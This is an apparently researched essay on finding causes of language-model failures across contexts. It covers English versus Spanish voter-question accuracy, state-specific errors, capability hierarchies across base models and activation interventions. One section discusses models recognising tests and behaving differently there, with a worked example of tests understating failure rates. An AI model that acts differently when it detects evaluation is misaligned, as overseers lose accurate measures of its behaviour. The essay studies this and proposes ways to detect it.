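Language is a trigger that testers can set themselves. De la Fuente and colleagues asked 15 ordinary voter questions per state in both English and Spanish. Across the six models, 71% of the English answers were accurate and complete, compared with 55% of the Spanish ones. Since the questions were otherwise the same and there were 900 answers in each language, the comparison is good evidence that asking in Spanish caused worse answers in this test, though it doesn't show how.

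The study rules out answer length as an explanation for the gap, because Spanish answers were at least as long as English ones. The gap was also not strongly related to how many people in a state speak Spanish. Most of the drop came from answers that were correct but left out something a voter needed. Literal translation sometimes made answers worse by confusing polling places with county election offices.

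A failure to search the web is another possible cause. Only about a third of the answers without citations were complete, and fewer than one in ten of the Spanish ones were. On the questions built around false claims, about 3% of English answers and one in six Spanish answers had no citations. If those shares were the same for ordinary questions, about 64% of the Spanish answers with citations would be complete, compared with 72% of the English ones. Missing searches could then account for around half of the 16-point gap.

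That calculation is only a guide to the next experiment. The models might skip searching on the questions they handle worst. If so, forcing them to search would help less than calculated. Testers could check this by sending the same Spanish questions with search forced on for a random half.

The language effect also seems to vary between models, though chance could explain the variation. The drop was 7 points for GPT-5.5, 14 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and more than 20 for three others. With 150 answers per model in each language, a rough test of whether all six drops are equal gives a p-value of about 0.06.

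Gardner also found a problem in Spanish. In three states, 32% of Spanish voting questions led to a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% of the same questions in English. De la Fuente and colleagues, by contrast, mostly found incomplete answers. Both tests show a language gap, but a fix that stops refusals might do nothing for answers that leave out deadlines.

The pattern of errors also differed between states. In Arizona, the best model was accurate and complete only 70% of the time, and all the models scored within 23 percentage points of each other. Five of the six gave an outdated deadline for fixing a problem with a ballot signature. In Ohio, scores ranged from 30% to 83%. De la Fuente and colleagues suggest that current information about Arizona was hard for any model to find, while the models differed in how well they handled Ohio's complicated rules. If so, updating official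 websites should help more in Arizona, and choosing a better model should help more in Ohio. Both explanations are plausible, but nobody has tested them by changing the suspected causes.

Recent rule changes could trigger failures in several states. Models also gave outdated answers about undated ballots in Pennsylvania, where a court changed the rule in 2025, and about who can witness an absentee ballot in Minnesota, where the law changed in 2024. But the researchers chose the ten states partly because their rules had changed or might soon change, so the overall failure rates may be too high for the rest of the country, though a rule change might still have the same effect there.

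Agreement between chatbots is weaker evidence than agreement between unrelated hospitals, because chatbots often draw on the same websites. Innovating for the Public Good's *FAKE POLLS, MISLEADING AI ANSWERS* (2026) describes a polling firm that admitted inventing its data. AI products had used its polls in answers about 15 races. An error that several chatbots take from one source may look like an invariant failure, then disappear from all of them once that source is gone.

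### When a model recognises a test

All the results so far come from tests, and a model may behave differently when its input looks like a test. In the causal graph, the context (test or ordinary use) affects cues in the prompt, such as tidy wording or an artificial scenario. These cues affect whether the model treats the conversation as a test, which can affect its answer and therefore whether it fails.

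The model still responds to a fully specified input the same way in every context. But an analyst who records only the topic and language of each prompt leaves out the cues, and so will find an arrow from context to failure in the causal graph.

For example, suppose a model fails 2% of the time when it recognises a test and 10% of the time otherwise. If it recognises 80% of test prompts and mistakes 5% of real prompts for tests, the failure rates are

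- in tests: 0.80 × 0.02 + 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.036
- in ordinary use: 0.05 × 0.02 + 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.096

The test understates the failure rate by more than half. Adding more tests doesn't help if they all contain the same cues, because the cues are then a quirk that every source context shares.

Models can often recognise tests when asked. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, asked models to sort 1,000 prompts and transcripts into tests and real use. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more test-like 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human baseline and 50% for guessing. The context arrow requires this ability, but having it doesn't prove that models behave differently as a result.

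Evaluators can test whether the cues change behaviour by adding or removing them at random while keeping the task the same. They can also compare the failure rate on artificial prompts with the rate in real conversations that users have agreed to share.

### Treating base models as contexts

The closest study to causal discovery across contexts for language models concerns their abilities. *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning* (Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues, 2025) uses scores on six benchmarks for more than 1,500 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard. Many of these models are adapted from the same *base model*, a network that a developer has trained on general text. A strong base model can raise every score at once, so one ability may appear to cause another when the base model affects both. The paper controls for this by treating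 each base model as a context.

The method assumes that a few hidden capabilities produce the benchmark scores, that the capabilities affect one another, and that all these relationships are linear. It searches for the independent part of each capability, which the others don't explain, and compares how that part has to be calculated in each context.

Suppose instruction-following affects mathematics. Each extra point of instruction-following adds 0.5 points to mathematics among versions of one base model and 0.8 points among versions of another. The independent part of mathematics is then

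- first base model: mathematics − 0.5 × instruction-following
- second base model: mathematics − 0.8 × instruction-following

The effect of instruction-following on mathematics varies in strength between contexts, so the formula for mathematics changes. The formula for instruction-following stays the same because instruction-following doesn't depend on mathematics. If mathematics affected instruction-following instead, the formula for mathematics would be the stable one. Which formula changes therefore shows the direction of the effect.

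Jin and colleagues found that general problem-solving ability affects instruction-following, which in turn affects mathematical reasoning. This suggests that training a model to follow instructions could also improve its mathematics scores.

The arrow may partly reflect how benchmarks are scored. A model that solves a problem but ignores the required answer format can be marked wrong, so better instruction-following could raise the score without improving the model's mathematics. If so, the effect would shrink with a grader that accepts more answer formats.

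The result also depends on the quality of the scores and the absence of other hidden common causes. For example, better training data might improve instruction-following and mathematics separately. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) examined more than 4,000 models from the same leaderboard and report substantial measurement noise in such aggregate scores. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes an earlier attempt to group the leaderboard's subtasks by capability, which never produced an acceptable fit.

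Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found that a single dimension could approximate scores on 39 benchmarks well. This is consistent with a chain of three capabilities, since capabilities that affect one another would also rise and fall together. But a simpler description can fit similar data, so the chain's fit alone is not strong evidence for it. The models on the leaderboard are also old by now, because it stopped updating in 2025, as *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) notes.

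Even if the chain is right, it covers only transfer across models. A developer could use it to guess which training will improve a new base model, but not by how much, because the method relies on effect strengths that vary. A company can't use it to predict whether a failure among its American users will also occur among its users in Mexico.

### Features inside the model

Engineers might find it easier to predict whether a failure will transfer if they could find its cause inside the model. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026) studied how four models represent relations such as "Paris is part of France". They looked for directions in the activations that stand for each larger category. They then tested whether these directions could identify the right category for a new item, and whether changing the activations along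 them altered the model's prediction. For example, they subtracted the direction for France from the representation of Paris, added the one for Germany, and checked whether the model now rated Germany as more likely.

In one model, Llama 3.1 8B, the directions identified the right category 75% of the time and changed the prediction as intended 56% of the time. Random changes of the same size worked only 0.14% of the time, so the directions had a causal effect.

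The effect depended on the subject. For research topics, the intervention succeeded in only 12% to 19% of cases across the four models, although the directions still identified the right category more than half the time. Directions from one domain were also much less effective at changing predictions in another, even though they could still largely identify the categories there.

An engineer could therefore find that a warning signal based on activations works in a new domain, but a repair that changes those activations does not. Sakata and colleagues did find a similar internal organisation across domains, so knowing the structure in one domain might make it easier to find in another. However, their study covers factual categories, and the causes of failures may not behave in the same way.

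*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) argues that a correlation between activations and behaviour supports only a claim of association. Changing the activations supports a claim about the average effect of that change on the prompts tested. Extending the claim further requires assumptions about which higher-level variables the activations represent. Those variables can be hard to identify because an intervention that works may have changed several related features at once. *H-Probes* (2026) acknowledges this limitation in its own experiments.

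### The study that is missing

No published study appears to run the full procedure on language-model failures, from finding triggers in several contexts to checking a forecast for a new one. Jin and colleagues infer a causal order but do not forecast failures among users. Guerdan and colleagues forecast average chatbot ratings for a new population but do not search for triggers.

An analyst could start with the election data, which would take little effort. De la Fuente and colleagues share their full dataset with researchers on request, and it includes 1,800 graded answers to ordinary voter questions from ten states. The analyst could label each question by whether the rule had changed recently and whether the question asked about it directly. They would then look for features that predict failure equally well in nine of the states, use those features to forecast failures in the tenth,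 and repeat this with each state left out in turn.

The main weakness would be the small number of questions. Each state has 180 answers, but they come from only 15 questions, each asked once per model and language. If three questions in a state concern a recently changed rule, they supply 36 answers but only three examples of the trigger. Adding new questions would therefore help much more than repeating the same ones.
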